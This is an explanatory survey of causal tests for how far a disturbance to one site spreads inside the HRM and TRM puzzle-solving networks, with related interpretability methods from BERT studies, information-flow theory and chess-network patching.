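# Causal tests for the locality of information flow in neural network activations

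## The question, the models and the kinds of evidence

A causal test of locality measures how far an effect travels inside a neural network. For example, a network that solves mazes on a 30 by 30 grid may keep a list of numbers for every cell and revise these lists many times before it gives a route. An experimenter stops the computation partway, adds random noise to the numbers for one cell, lets the computation continue, and compares the numbers with those from an undisturbed run on the same maze. The test measures whether they differ only at the disturbed cell and its neighbours along the route, or all over the maze.

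*Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning* (Miyanishi and Morimura, 2026) gave this kind of test a general form and applied it mainly to two small puzzle-solving networks, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) and the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). Each network keeps two sets of internal numbers, labelled "high-level" and "low-level". The high-level set is commonly described as planning for the whole puzzle while the low-level set works out nearby details. The test provides a way to check that description.

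A network's activations are the numbers it computes between its input and its output. The network's weights are fixed after training, but its activations change with every puzzle and, in HRM and TRM, with every step. Both networks arrange their activations in arrays with one row of 512 numbers per cell. A site is a position in such an array that corresponds to a place in the task, so a maze has 900 sites and a Sudoku grid has 81. *Resample the Answer* (2026) reports that TRM's released code puts 16 extra rows in front of the cells. These rows are not sites because they match no place on the grid.

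The puzzle determines which cells are neighbours, so we can describe sites inside the network as near or far from each other. However, the row for one maze cell can also hold information about distant cells, because the network mixes rows as it computes.

### The three puzzle tasks

Maze-Hard is a set of 30-by-30 mazes whose shortest route from start to goal is longer than 110 steps. A route counts as correct only if it is valid and no shorter one exists.

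Sudoku Extreme is a set of 9-by-9 Sudoku puzzles so hard that a good solver program has to guess and backtrack about 22 times per puzzle on average. The network must fill in the whole grid, and a single wrong digit makes the answer wrong.

Each ARC-AGI task shows two or three pairs of coloured grids, and a single rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver must infer the rule and apply it to a new grid, and has two attempts.

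### How HRM and TRM compute an answer

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, introduced HRM. The network first turns the symbol in each cell (wall, digit, colour) into a row of numbers; call the resulting array x. It also carries two arrays of the same shape, the high-level state H and the low-level state L, which start from fixed random values. Two modules, f and g, update them:

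L ← f(L + H + x)

H ← g(H + L)

Each module is a four-layer Transformer, a type of network whose attention layers let every row use information from every other row. The additions inside the brackets work row by row, so information moves between cells only inside f and g.

In each cycle, L changes several times while H stays fixed, and then H changes once. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) notes in *Less is More* that all of HRM's experiments used two L updates per cycle and two cycles per pass, which gives the order L, L, H, L, L, H. The model runs for up to 16 passes, and each pass after the first starts from the previous pass's final H and L. An output layer converts each row of H into probabilities for the symbol in that cell, and the most probable symbol becomes the answer for that cell, so L affects the answer only through H.

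Jolicoeur-Martineau built TRM as a simplification. It keeps the two states but replaces f and g with a single two-layer network:

L ← f(L + H + x)

H ← f(H + L)

TRM uses the same weights for L and H updates, and the only signal of which update to perform is whether the puzzle x is part of the sum. Its standard schedule has three cycles of six L updates and one H update, for 21 network calls per pass, compared with HRM's six. The versions that Miyanishi and Morimura studied used four L updates per cycle on mazes and ARC-AGI, and six on Sudoku. TRM has about 7 million parameters to HRM's 27 million, yet it is more accurate. Jolicoeur-Martineau reports 85.3% for TRM and 74.5% for HRM on Maze-Hard, and 87.4% and 55.0% on Sudoku Extreme. TRM's Sudoku figure is for a variant that replaces attention with a simpler layer, which also mixes information across all 81 cells.

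This difference matters for a test of locality because f and g in HRM have separate weights and could have learned to reach different distances. In TRM, H and L share one network, so any difference in their reach must come from the network's inputs at that moment.

### The belief that H plans globally and L refines locally

Wang and colleagues modelled HRM on the brain, where higher areas work more slowly than lower ones. They say the high-level module (H) does "slow, abstract planning" and the low-level module (L) does "rapid, detailed computations". Later papers describe the split in more spatial terms. Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, summarise the intuition as global abstractions for H and local reasoning for L, though they doubt that the split helps. *Steering Recurrent Reasoners at Inference Time with Readout Feedback* (2026) still describes TRM's two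 states as designed to capture global structure and local detail.

The belief conflates how often a state changes, how abstract its contents are, and how far across the grid its updates reach. The design specifies only the first. A state that changes rarely could still change without moving information between cells. HRM's wiring also gives no reason to expect one state's updates to reach further than the other's, since f and g have identical architectures and both can connect any two cells. Miyanishi and Morimura therefore treat "H is global" as a hypothesis, and point out that a label does not determine how far an update reaches.

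Wang and colleagues offer some evidence of a division of labour between H and L. They computed the participation ratio, which estimates how many independent dimensions a set of activations occupies. In an HRM trained on Sudoku, it was about 90 for H and 30 for L, while in an untrained copy it was about 41 and 42. So training makes H and L different. But Wang and colleagues call this evidence correlational, and the number of dimensions doesn't show how far information has travelled, since a state could use 90 dimensions to store 90 kinds of purely local fact.

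Jolicoeur-Martineau rejects the hierarchical interpretation. She argues that arguments from biology are remote from artificial networks and make it hard to tell which part of HRM helps and why. She proposes instead that H is the current answer in encoded form and L holds the intermediate reasoning. When she passed both states of a Sudoku run through the output layer, only H gave the solution. Her accuracy tests on Sudoku Extreme also fit this reading. TRM scored 87.4% with its two states, 77.6% when she split L into several, and 71.9% with one state. Going back to separate modules for H and L lowered the score to 82.4%.

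Asadulaev, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Reasoning in TRMs is Secretly a Policy Improvement Operator*, give a reason why the states would settle into these roles. The training signal scores only what the output layer reads from H, which pushes H towards valid answers. It affects L only through L's effect on H, so L is free to become a scratchpad. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) explains the second state differently, arguing that a slow, delayed update protects against overfitting. In its runs, a single-state network solved more than 99% of the training puzzles but at most 57.4% of the test puzzles.

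HRM seems to perform about as well without its hierarchy. Ge and colleagues removed the H module, doubled the L module to eight layers, and got similar or slightly better accuracy in less than half the running time.

This is strong evidence that HRM's accuracy does not depend on a hierarchy, but only weak evidence against "H is global", because a network that has both H and L may develop a division of labour even if it could manage without one. If H is a draft of the answer, one might well expect its updates to be fairly local, because the output layer reads each cell's symbol from that cell's row of H alone, so each row has to preserve its own cell's content. Miyanishi and Morimura's measurements tend to support this.

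### Observing a network and intervening on it

Most of what people believe about HRM comes from observation, which means recording activations during an ordinary run and interpreting them. Researchers can decode an intermediate state by passing it through the output layer early and reading the draft answer. They can plot an attention map, which shows how heavily each row draws on every other row. They can also train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some fact about the puzzle from the activations.

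Observation is easy and often suggestive, but it leaves a lot of room for interpretation. Wang and colleagues decoded HRM's drafts on Sudoku and saw something like a depth-first search, with wrong turns and backtracking. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, tracked the error on individual Sudoku puzzles from pass to pass. They found long plateaus that ended in a sudden drop to zero, and concluded that HRM mostly guesses. Neither the drafts nor the error curves can show which cell's activation made another cell change. If two neighbouring cells fill in one after the other, the second may depend on the first, or both may depend on something the network computed earlier.

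An intervention changes an activation and keeps everything else the same. HRM and TRM suit this well because they are deterministic, so a second run on the same puzzle repeats the first exactly. Any difference between a run with the intervention and a run without it must therefore come from the intervention.

Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, show how far the two kinds of evidence can come apart. Their probes could tell from a cell's row in H, with 88.3% accuracy, whether that cell broke Sudoku's row rule. They then took the direction in the activations that a probe relied on and removed it. HRM's performance changed little, and by about as much as when they removed a random direction. The information was there to read, yet HRM did not depend on that direction to solve puzzles. (It may hold the same information in other directions too, so this does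 not prove that the information goes unused.)

The same study also intervened on whole states, and the results fit no fixed division of roles between H and L. On Sudoku, stopping H from updating early in the run lowered cell accuracy by about 9 percentage points, while stopping L had almost no effect. On mazes, Rodrigues and Kang used donor patching, which replaces a state with the one the network computes on a different puzzle. A donor L destroyed 43% to 56% of the valid routes from the fourth step onward, whereas a donor H did little harm until the final step. The partial route on mazes therefore seems to be stored in L, which is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of H as the current answer and L as notes.

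These experiments are causal, but they alter every cell at once. They can show that a state matters and when it matters, but not how far one cell's influence extends. To measure that, the experimenter has to disturb a single site, the source site, and record the change at all the others. Miyanishi and Morimura summarize these changes as a locality score, the share of the total change that falls inside a region around the source site. They fix the region before measuring.

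### Sparse autoencoders and Jacobians

Miyanishi and Morimura also use two other tools. One is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that rewrites an activation in a form that people may find easier to read. Individually, the 512 numbers in a row seldom have a clear meaning. The SAE learns a longer list of directions, called its dictionary, and approximates each activation as a sum of a few of them, each multiplied by a coefficient. Miyanishi and Morimura train separate SAEs for H and L, each with 2,048 directions. Training minimizes the approximation error plus a penalty that grows with the size of the coefficients, so most coefficients end up at zero. A direction, with its coefficient on a given input, is a sparse feature. A researcher can observe which cells a feature is active in, or intervene by setting its coefficient to zero, rebuilding the activation and letting the network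 continue. This intervention removes a direction that may be active at many sites at once, so it is a different experiment from disturbing one site.

The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives that describes how a network's later activations respond to very small changes in earlier ones. For a source site v and another site u, it contains a block of 512 by 512 derivatives, one for each pair of numbers in the two rows. Multiplying a tiny change at v by this block gives, to a close approximation, the resulting change at u. Miyanishi and Morimura condense each block into a single strength of influence:

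K[u, v] = ‖∂z[u] / ∂z[v]‖

Here z[v] is the earlier row at v, z[u] is the later row at u, and the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of all the squared derivatives in the block. Computing K for every pair of sites gives a map of which cells can influence which. The derivatives come from a clean run, so making the map requires no disturbance, but the map holds only for disturbances close to zero. A network's response is generally not proportional to the size of the disturbance, so a large disturbance can have effects that the derivatives miss. Miyanishi and Morimura therefore use the Jacobian to describe the network's structure around a particular run, and base their causal claims on noise of a definite size.

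## How the locality score is built

The experimenter obtains a locality score in five steps:

1. Run the network on a puzzle without any disturbance and save its state at a chosen moment, the reading point.
2. Run it again on the same puzzle, stop before the reading point, and add random noise of a calibrated size to the row of the source site. All other rows stay as they are.
3. Let the network continue to the reading point and save the state again.
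4. At every site, subtract the clean row from the disturbed row and take the norm of the difference (the square root of the sum of its 512 squared numbers).
5. Add up the norms inside the source site's region and divide by the sum of the norms over all sites.

Miyanishi and Morimura give this calculation as their Equation 2. In the notation introduced above for the Jacobian, with a tilde for the run with noise, it is:

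Loc(v) = Σ_{u ∈ R(v)} ‖z̃[u] − z[u]‖ / Σ_{u ∈ V} ‖z̃[u] − z[u]‖

Here v is the source site and u stands for each site in turn. At the reading point, the row at u is z[u] in the clean run and z̃[u] in the run with noise at v. R(v) is the region that counts as local to v, and V is the set of all valid sites. TRM's 16 extra rows are not sites, so neither sum includes changes in them. The score ranges from 0, if none of the change stays inside the region, to 1, if all of it does.

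The norm measures how much a row has changed, but not what has changed. If the noise erases the digit stored in one row and shifts another row in a way that does not affect the output layer's result, both changes can have the same norm.

The equation doesn't specify which state receives the noise or which state the experimenter reads. Miyanishi and Morimura call each combination a channel. In the within-H channel, they disturb and read the high-level state (H). In the within-L channel, they disturb and read the low-level state (L). In the cross-HH channel, they disturb H in one cycle and read it in the next. The score depends heavily on how much computation runs between adding the noise and reading the state. If the experimenter read the state immediately, before any attention layer had run, all of the change would still be at the source site and every network would score 1.

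Each score describes one source site in one puzzle, so the experimenter repeats the procedure for many source sites and averages the scores. This average gives each source site the same weight, however much change it caused. Suppose one source site causes a total change of 2, with 1 inside its region, and another causes a total change of 300, with 30 inside. Their scores are .50 and .10, which average .30. Dividing the combined change inside the regions by the combined total change would instead give 31/302, or about .10. Both summaries are legitimate, but source sites with hardly any effect can strongly affect the average of scores.

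### Regions and baselines

The puzzle determines the region, and Miyanishi and Morimura use a different rule for each task.

On mazes, the region contains the cells at a path distance of at most one from the source cell, which are the source cell itself and the cells one step before and after it on the route. Two cells on opposite sides of a wall can be next to each other on the grid but 50 steps apart on the route, and they then count as distant.

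On Sudoku, the region is the 3-by-3 box that contains the source cell. On ARC-AGI, it is the object that contains the source cell, meaning all the cells reachable from it by moving between adjacent cells of the same colour.

A large region contains more of the change than a small one even if the change has no spatial pattern. Miyanishi and Morimura therefore compare each score with a geometry-matched baseline, the score that would result if every valid site changed by the same amount. If the region contains k of the n valid sites and each site changes by c, the baseline is kc/nc = k/n. For a Sudoku box, this is 9/81 = .111. For a cell in the middle of a 115-cell maze route, it is 3/115 = .026, counting only the cells on the route as valid sites. Since Wang and colleagues kept only mazes with a shortest route of more than 110 steps, the baseline on Maze-Hard is never much higher than .026.

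Experimenters need to calculate a separate baseline for each object in ARC-AGI because the objects vary in size. In a 10-by-10 grid, a four-cell object has a baseline of 0.04 and a 40-cell object has one of 0.40. A score of 0.45 would be about 11 times the baseline for the small object but only slightly above it for the large one.

The ARC-AGI region also suits some tasks better than others. It works well when the rule recolours each object according to its own size, because most of the necessary information is inside the object. It works less well when the rule moves each object three cells to the right, because a network that solves the task has to carry information out of the region. Rodrigues and Kang consider interventions on activations hard to interpret on ARC-AGI because the tasks have so little in common. Miyanishi and Morimura acknowledge that some tasks require transformations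 across the boundaries of same-colour objects.

### Fixing the region before measuring

An experimenter who chooses the region after seeing the changes can make almost any network appear local. Suppose that 80 Sudoku cells change by random amounts between 0 and 1, with no spatial pattern. Eight cells chosen in advance would contain about 10% of the total change on average, while the eight cells that changed the most would contain about 19%. The larger share looks like a preference for those cells, but it arises only because they were selected for having changed the most.

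*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, a guide for writers and reviewers of scientific papers, calls this circular analysis, or "double dipping". The error is to use the same data both to define what to test and to test it, and the guide mentions choosing a region of interest as a common example. A milder form would be to try the box, the row and the column and report whichever scored highest.

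Fixing the region in advance prevents this error, but the region may still describe the task poorly. In Sudoku, each row, column and box must contain every digit exactly once, so 20 other cells directly constrain each cell: eight in its box, six more in its row and six more in its column. The box region leaves out 12 of them.

In a hypothetical network that passes information only along rows and columns, the source cell changes by 10, the 12 row and column cells outside its box change by 1 each, and nothing else changes. The score for the box region is 10/22 = .45, all of it from the source cell, since no other cell in the box has changed. The score is 1 for the 21-cell region that contains the source cell and every cell that constrains it. This network follows the rules of Sudoku exactly, yet the box score would make it seem that over half of the change had reached unrelated cells.

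A wider region has a higher baseline, so it isn't automatically better. The 21-cell region has a baseline of 21/81 = .259, more than twice that of the box. If the change favours the box, the wider region will give a higher score but a smaller multiple of its baseline.

Miyanishi and Morimura note that their regions do not cover every relevant spatial relation, and add a finer breakdown for Sudoku. For each pair of different cells, they record whether the two share a box, a row, a column or none of these. Cells that share a box and also a row or column count as sharing a box. If the change were spread evenly over the 80 cells other than the source, the shares would be 8/80 = .10 for the box, 6/80 = .075 each for the row and the column, and 60/80 = .75 for the rest. This breakdown is more informative than a single score because it shows the results under several definitions of "local" without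 anyone having to choose one afterwards.

### The source site's own share

All three regions include the source site, because a maze cell is at distance zero from itself, a Sudoku cell lies in its own box, and an ARC cell belongs to its own object. The Sudoku baseline is therefore nine cells out of 81, or .111. Without the source cell, it would be eight out of 80, or .10.

The experimenter adds noise at the source site, and much of it is likely to remain there. Each Transformer layer adds a row's previous contents to whatever attention brings in from other rows (a residual connection), so a disturbed row tends to stay disturbed. The baseline does not account for this and assumes that the source site changes by the same amount as every other site.

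As a result, a network can score far above the baseline even when the source site's neighbours change no more than distant sites do. In an invented Sudoku run, the source cell changes by 10 and each of the other 80 cells changes by 0.25, for a total change of 10 + 80 × 0.25 = 30. The source cell's box accounts for 10 + 8 × 0.25 = 12 of this, so the score is 12/30 = .40, or 3.6 times the baseline. Without the source cell, the rest of the box accounts for 2 of the remaining 20, or .10, which is the share expected by chance. The score exceeds the baseline only because of the change at the source cell itself.

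In another run, the source cell again changes by 10, but the eight other box cells change by 1 each and the 72 cells outside the box change by only 0.2 each. The total is 10 + 8 + 14.4 = 32.4, and the score is 18/32.4 = .556. Without the source cell, the box contains 8 of the remaining 22.4, or .357, which is more than three times the share expected by chance.

The scores of .40 and .556 both look like evidence of locality, although only the run that scored .556 involves any local transport. Even that difference could disappear. If each of the 80 other cells changed by 0.122, with no preference for the box, the score would also be .556:

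| Invented run | Source cell | Each other box cell | Each cell outside the box | Locality score | Source share | Box share without source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Even spread | 10 | 0.25 | 0.25 | .400 | .333 | .100 |
| Local transport | 10 | 1 | 0.2 | .556 | .309 | .357 |
| Weaker even spread | 10 | 0.122 | 0.122 | .556 | .506 | .100 |
| Same change everywhere | 1 | 1 | 1 | .111 | .012 | .100 |

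The source share is the part of the total change that remains at the source site. If we write s for the source share and q for the region's share of everything else, the locality score is:

Loc = s + (1 − s)q

When the rest of the change is spread evenly across a Sudoku grid, q is .10 and the score is .10 + .90s. The score can therefore be anywhere from .10 to 1 without local transport, depending on the source share s.

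The problem is worse on mazes because the region is a smaller part of the whole. Suppose the source share is again one third and the rest of the change is spread evenly along a 115-cell route. The score is then .345, or 13 times the maze baseline, whereas the same source share gave 3.6 times the baseline on Sudoku. Calling the network "13 times more local than chance" on mazes would be arithmetically correct, but the figure would not measure its use of neighbouring cells. The higher ratio also would not show that the network is more local on mazes than on Sudoku.

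Using norms at least limits the source site's weight. If the experimenter summed squared norms instead, as one might to measure a signal's energy, the first two runs in the table would score .957 and .974. The source cell would dominate the score, and local transport would barely affect it.

Leaving the source site out of the score would throw away useful information. A disturbance that stays at its source shows that the network keeps that site's contents separate from the rest, which is a kind of locality. The share without the source site can also be misleading when very little change has left it. If the source cell changed by 10, the other box cells by 0.001 each and the cells outside the box by 0.0002 each, the box share without the source cell would still be .357, though only about 0.2% of the change would have left the source cell.

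It is better to report the source share and the region's share of the remaining change separately, each with its own baseline, along with the total change. These show how much of the disturbance stayed at the source, whether the rest favoured nearby sites, and whether the total change was large enough to matter. This matters in practice for HRM and TRM. In Miyanishi and Morimura's heatmaps for HRM on mazes, the within-H change is concentrated at the source cells, and in their Sudoku breakdown, which excludes the source cell, the shares for noise stay close to chance.

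### Earlier measures of one token's influence

Researchers have been asking a similar question about language models since well before HRM. These models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keep a row of numbers for each one. The researchers ask how much the rows for the other tokens change if the network can't use one token.

In *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) ran sentences through a network normally up to a chosen layer, where they stopped the other tokens from attending to one token. They compared the other tokens' activations with those from an ordinary run. Their distance measure compares two large collections of activations, so it gives one figure for a whole class of tokens, such as rare words. It ignores any difference that a linear transformation could undo. Rare tokens generally influenced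 the others more than frequent ones did. In a translation model, this effect was extreme at the first layer, but it disappeared when they trained the model with a tenth of its input tokens replaced at random.

Voita and colleagues measured only the other tokens, so change that stays at the source could not inflate their results. They had no equivalent of a region, so their figures show how strongly a token affects the rest of the sentence but not whether the effect is mostly on its neighbours.

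In *Perturbed Masking*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020) measured influence between pairs of words in BERT, a language model trained to fill in hidden words. They hid one word and recorded BERT's activation at that position, then hid a second word as well and measured how far the activation at the first position moved. Doing this for every pair gave them a matrix of influences, much like the heatmaps behind a locality score. They then used the matrix to work out which word each word depends on grammatically. Distances between activations gave the right answer for 41.7% of words in one collection of sentences, compared with 34.1% for differences in predicted probability. Linking each word to the next one gave 35.0%, so much of the structure they recovered was simple and local.

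Wu and colleagues also used the matrix to divide sentences into phrases. They looked for splits with high average influence within each part and low average influence between parts, excluding each word's influence on itself. Because the regions here are derived from the matrix, using the same matrix to prove that influence stays within phrases would be circular. Wu and colleagues instead checked the phrases against trees drawn by linguists. Their method scored 42.1 on a standard measure of agreement, only a little better than the 39.8 for a rule that always branches to the right.

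Reporting the source share separately also has a precedent in *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019), which used derivatives to estimate how much each input token contributes to the activation at each position in BERT. The median contribution of the token at the same position was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. The paper reported the contributions of other tokens by distance, from immediate neighbours to those more than ten places away, and found that the context BERT takes in is mostly local. A similar breakdown by distance would work well for mazes, where a one-step cutoff treats a change that travels two cells along a corridor the same as one that crosses the whole maze.

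*Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi et al., 2021) splits the output of each individual attention block (an attention layer with its residual connection and a normalization step) exactly into a part from the token's own row and a part from all the other rows. Going by attention weights alone, 97.1% of the output in BERT would seem to come from other tokens, but the figure is 18.8% when the residual connection and normalization are included.

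At that rate, a row would keep about 81% of its own contents in each block. This complicates comparisons between HRM and TRM, because a module has four layers in HRM and two in TRM. Suppose, for illustration, that the source share shrank at BERT's rate in each layer of both networks. About 66% of a disturbance would remain at the source site after a two-layer update and 43% after a four-layer update. If the rest spread evenly over a Sudoku grid, the scores would be about .69 and .49. The network with fewer layers would look more local even though neither favored nearby cells. We shouldn't expect HRM and TRM to follow BERT's rate, but the example gives another reason to publish the source share when comparing architectures.

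Another difference is that Brunner and colleagues divide by the total influence that one position receives, whereas the locality score in Equation 2 divides by the total change that one source site causes. The two methods can give quite different answers. Suppose noise at site A changes A, B and C by 10 each, noise at B changes only B by 10, and noise at C changes only C by 10. All of the change that B causes stays at B, but only half of the influence on B comes from B, and the other half comes from A. When Miyanishi and Morimura compute locality from the Jacobian, they too divide by the influence that each site receives, and they count only the site itself as local. Their figures are therefore not directly comparable with the scores from noise.

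*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) introduced a more selective intervention called value zeroing. In an attention layer, each row produces queries and keys, which determine how strongly the rows attend to one another, and values, which carry the content they pass on. Value zeroing sets one token's values to zero and measures how much each row of the layer's output changes. The queries and keys are left alone, so the attention pattern stays the same and the change reflects only the missing content. In a test on sentences where a single cue word determines the correct grammatical form, value zeroing showed that BERT drew on the cue word, most strongly in the layers where a probe could best recover the word's grammatical number.

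The paper also questions how Kobayashi and colleagues interpret their ratio. A residual connection carries a row forward, but by the later layers that row already contains information from other tokens, so preserving its contents may preserve their information too. Similarly, a large source share shows that the disturbance stayed in one row, but not that it affected information about only one cell.

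Another objection applies to methods that alter a token's whole row, as the locality test does. Noise in a row changes its queries and keys as well as its values, so it also changes the attention pattern. This is a good reason to prefer value zeroing for finding out which tokens supplied the content in an ordinary run. Miyanishi and Morimura want to measure the full effect of changing one site, including shifts in attention. Still, the objection affects how we should interpret changes at distant sites. A distant cell may change because it has received something from the source cell, or because it now attends less to the source cell and more to other cells, and the norm of the change doesn't distinguish these cases.

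## When a spreading change counts as information flow

Miyanishi and Morimura present their framework as a way to measure whether information flow stays among nearby cells or crosses into distant ones. The locality score from Equation 2 measures something narrower, the size of the change that noise causes at each site. Suppose noise at site v changes the row at site u. A reader might conclude any of the following:

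- Influence: noise at v changes u.
- Dependence: in ordinary runs, the contents of u depend on the contents of v.
- Transfer: u receives information from v about a particular fact, such as the digit that belongs in one cell.

The score directly supports only influence. Dependence and transfer are stronger claims, and each needs evidence of its own.

### From influence to dependence

Noise can push a row into a state that it never reaches on a real puzzle. Suppose u equals max(0, v − 5), and v stays between 0 and 1 in every ordinary run. Then u is 0 in all of those runs, whatever the value of v. If noise raises v to 7, u jumps to 2. This change shows that v can influence u, but the network never uses that influence to solve a puzzle.

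A site may also rely on v without responding to noise there, if it also relies on other sites that hold the same content. Suppose three sites hold the same bit (a 0 or a 1) and u takes the majority. In ordinary runs u depends entirely on these three sites, yet flipping the bit at only one of them leaves u unchanged.

To show that u depends on v, the experimenter has to replace v's contents with contents it has in other ordinary runs, leave the other rows unchanged, and find that u changes. Even then some doubt remains, because a row from one puzzle and the rows from another may never occur together in an ordinary run.

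### Information about a message

*Information Flow in Computational Systems* (Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover, 2020) points out that neuroscientists use "information flow" in two senses. The first is one brain area's influence on another, whatever passes between them. The second is the flow of information about a specific variable, such as which picture an animal is looking at. The paper calls this variable the message, M, and defines information flow only in the second sense. The locality score measures information flow in the first sense.

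They model a system as a set of nodes that send values to each other along connections, called edges, at fixed time steps. A value that a node keeps in memory counts as one it sends to itself. M enters at the start and varies from run to run. In a network like HRM, each run would use a different puzzle, and M could be the correct digit for one cell.

Their definition uses mutual information, I(M; X), which measures in bits how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about M. It is zero exactly when M and X are independent. The conditional version, I(M; X | Y), measures how much knowing X further reduces uncertainty about M for someone who already knows Y.

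The obvious definition would be that a value X carries information about M whenever I(M; X) is above zero. Venkatesh and colleagues reject it because of a small example. Node A holds M, a fair coin flip recorded as 0 or 1, and node C makes an independent coin flip, Z. A sends node B the value M ⊕ Z, which is 0 if the two bits are equal and 1 if they differ. C sends B the value Z. B then combines the two values with the same operation and recovers M:

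| M | Z | A sends M ⊕ Z | C sends Z | B recovers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

M is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever value A sends, and the same is true for C, so neither value gives any information about M unless it is combined with the other, in which case the two determine M. Under the obvious definition, which considers each value separately, information about M would disappear from the system while A and C were sending their values and then reappear at B. Venkatesh and colleagues require a definition that rules this out.

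The one they settle on is that an edge E carries information about M if there is some set S of other edges, at the same time step, for which

I(M; X(E) | X(S)) > 0

Here X(E) is the value on edge E, and X(S) the values on the edges in S. The set S may be empty, which covers the simple case. In the example, let S contain only C's edge. Once Z is known, M ⊕ Z determines M, so the conditional mutual information is 1 bit and A's edge carries information about M.

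The definition has to allow conditioning on any set S of other edges. If A mixed M with two coin flips from two different nodes, conditioning on one other edge at a time would miss the flow, because recovering M requires both flips. Conditioning on all the other edges at once would miss the flow if A sent M ⊕ Z along two routes, because each copy would make the other redundant.

Under this definition, C's edge also carries information about M, even though C never had access to M. Venkatesh and colleagues call such a node an orphan. They accept orphans because M ⊕ Z and Z are statistically interchangeable: each is a fair coin flip on its own, and together they determine M, so no measure based on observation alone could distinguish them. In return, the definition guarantees that if the values a node sends out depend on M, an unbroken path of edges carrying information about M leads from the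 input to that node.

### Why the size of a change does not reveal its content

In the same example, if an experimenter flips the bit that A sends, B's result changes by 1, whatever M and Z are. In a second network, A ignores M and sends W ⊕ Z, where W is another coin flip. B recovers W and has no information about M, but flipping A's bit still changes B's result by 1. A score that uses norms would be the same for both networks, though only the first transmits M.

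This happens because the experimenter adds the noise after the network has computed v's contents. The change at u shows how the rest of the network responds to v, but not what v's contents reflect about the puzzle. Averaging over more puzzles doesn't help, because mutual information depends on how a site's contents vary with M from puzzle to puzzle, whereas each norm compares two runs on one puzzle and discards the direction of the change.

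One could also add noise and measure information instead of the size of the change. Mattsson, Michaud and Hoel (2020), in *Examining the causal structures of deep neural networks using information theory*, do this with a quantity called effective information. They set each unit in a layer to an independent random state, with every state equally likely, and compute the mutual information between these states and the next layer's. Because they set the first layer's states at random, any mutual information must come from that layer's effect on the next.

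However, this is information about the noise. Mattsson and colleagues want a measure that does not depend on any dataset, so they deliberately ignore which states occur in practice. Effective information therefore measures how well one layer could distinguish the states of another, but not what information that layer receives about M when the network solves a puzzle.

Their results also show that a strong response can carry little information. For a single connection into a unit whose output lies between 0 and 1, effective information peaks at a weight of about 2.72 and then falls. With a very large weight, most disturbances push the output to its maximum, so the output hardly depends on which disturbance the experimenter chose.

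Effective information also takes a lot of computation to measure. Mattsson and colleagues used ten million random samples per measurement and shrank images of digits to 5 by 5 pixels so that no layer had more than 25 units. By comparison, a single row in HRM or TRM has 512 numbers.

### Donor patching as a test of content

In donor patching, the new activations come from an ordinary run on another input, which the experimenter can choose to differ from the original in a known way.

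In the coin-flip network, donor patching can distinguish A from the orphan C, which observation alone cannot do. If the donor run has the opposite M and the same Z, replacing A's bit with the donor's makes B output the donor's M. Replacing C's bit has no effect, because Z is the same in both runs.

The result depends on the choice of donor. A donor picked at random may also differ in Z, so replacing A's bit gives B the donor's M half of the time and the opposite value the other half. B's result often changes, but it matches the donor only at the rate expected by chance. Replacing both bits together always transfers the donor's M. HRM and TRM contain no coin flips, but some other property of the puzzle could act as Z.

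Good evidence of transfer from v to u therefore requires a donor that differs from the original in the fact of interest and in as little else as possible. The experimenter also has to find the donor's version of that fact at u. A drop in accuracy is not enough, because scrambling a row also lowers it.

### Patching a chess network one square at a time

The best-known use of donor patching on a board is by Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. They studied the network that proposes moves in Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program, without the program's usual search. The network is a 15-layer Transformer with one row for each of the 64 squares, so a square is a site in the same sense as a maze cell.

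Jenner and colleagues tested whether the chess network Leela works out future moves before choosing the current one. They started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solves but a weaker version does not. Each puzzle has a single winning first move, followed by the opponent's best reply and then the player's next move, which they call the third move.

They made each donor position by changing one piece or square on the board. They generated many changes at random and kept those that strongly affected Leela's choice of move but hardly affected the weaker network's. This favours details that matter for tactics over those that a simple rule of thumb would pick up. They then replaced the row for one square in one layer with the donor's row and ran the remaining layers. They recorded the log odds of the correct first move, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the move's probability.

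In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability of 50% down to 13%. Jenner and colleagues also took the largest effect among the remaining 61 squares in each puzzle, excluding the square where the first move lands and the square they had changed on the board. These maxima averaged only 0.55, enough to take 50% down to about 37%, so the typical square must have had an even smaller effect.

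The important square changes from layer to layer. In early layers it is the square that differs on the donor's board, in middle layers the third move's landing square, and in late layers the first move's. Jenner and colleagues traced part of the last shift to a single attention head, one of the parallel units in an attention layer. They zeroed the one weight through which the first move's landing square draws on the third move's. This lowered the log odds of the correct move by over 1.5 in more than 10% of puzzles.

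This is good evidence that the network's choice depends on particular squares in ordinary play, and it comes fairly close to showing transfer. The donor boards differ from the originals in one small detail, and a probe could read the third move from the network's activations with 92% accuracy. But the test can miss a square that matters, because replacing a row that is the same on both boards has no effect, however much information it holds.

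Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the method to the player's next two moves, the fifth and seventh, and found that the results depend heavily on the type of puzzle. Patching the fifth move's landing square had a strong effect in some types and almost none in others. The attention head that Jenner and colleagues identified was the most important one in puzzles where the opponent captures the piece that has just moved, but it mattered less in other puzzles. Such captures are common in the original data, where the first two moves land on the same square in 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% before selection, so the average of 1.88 mainly describes positions of this kind.

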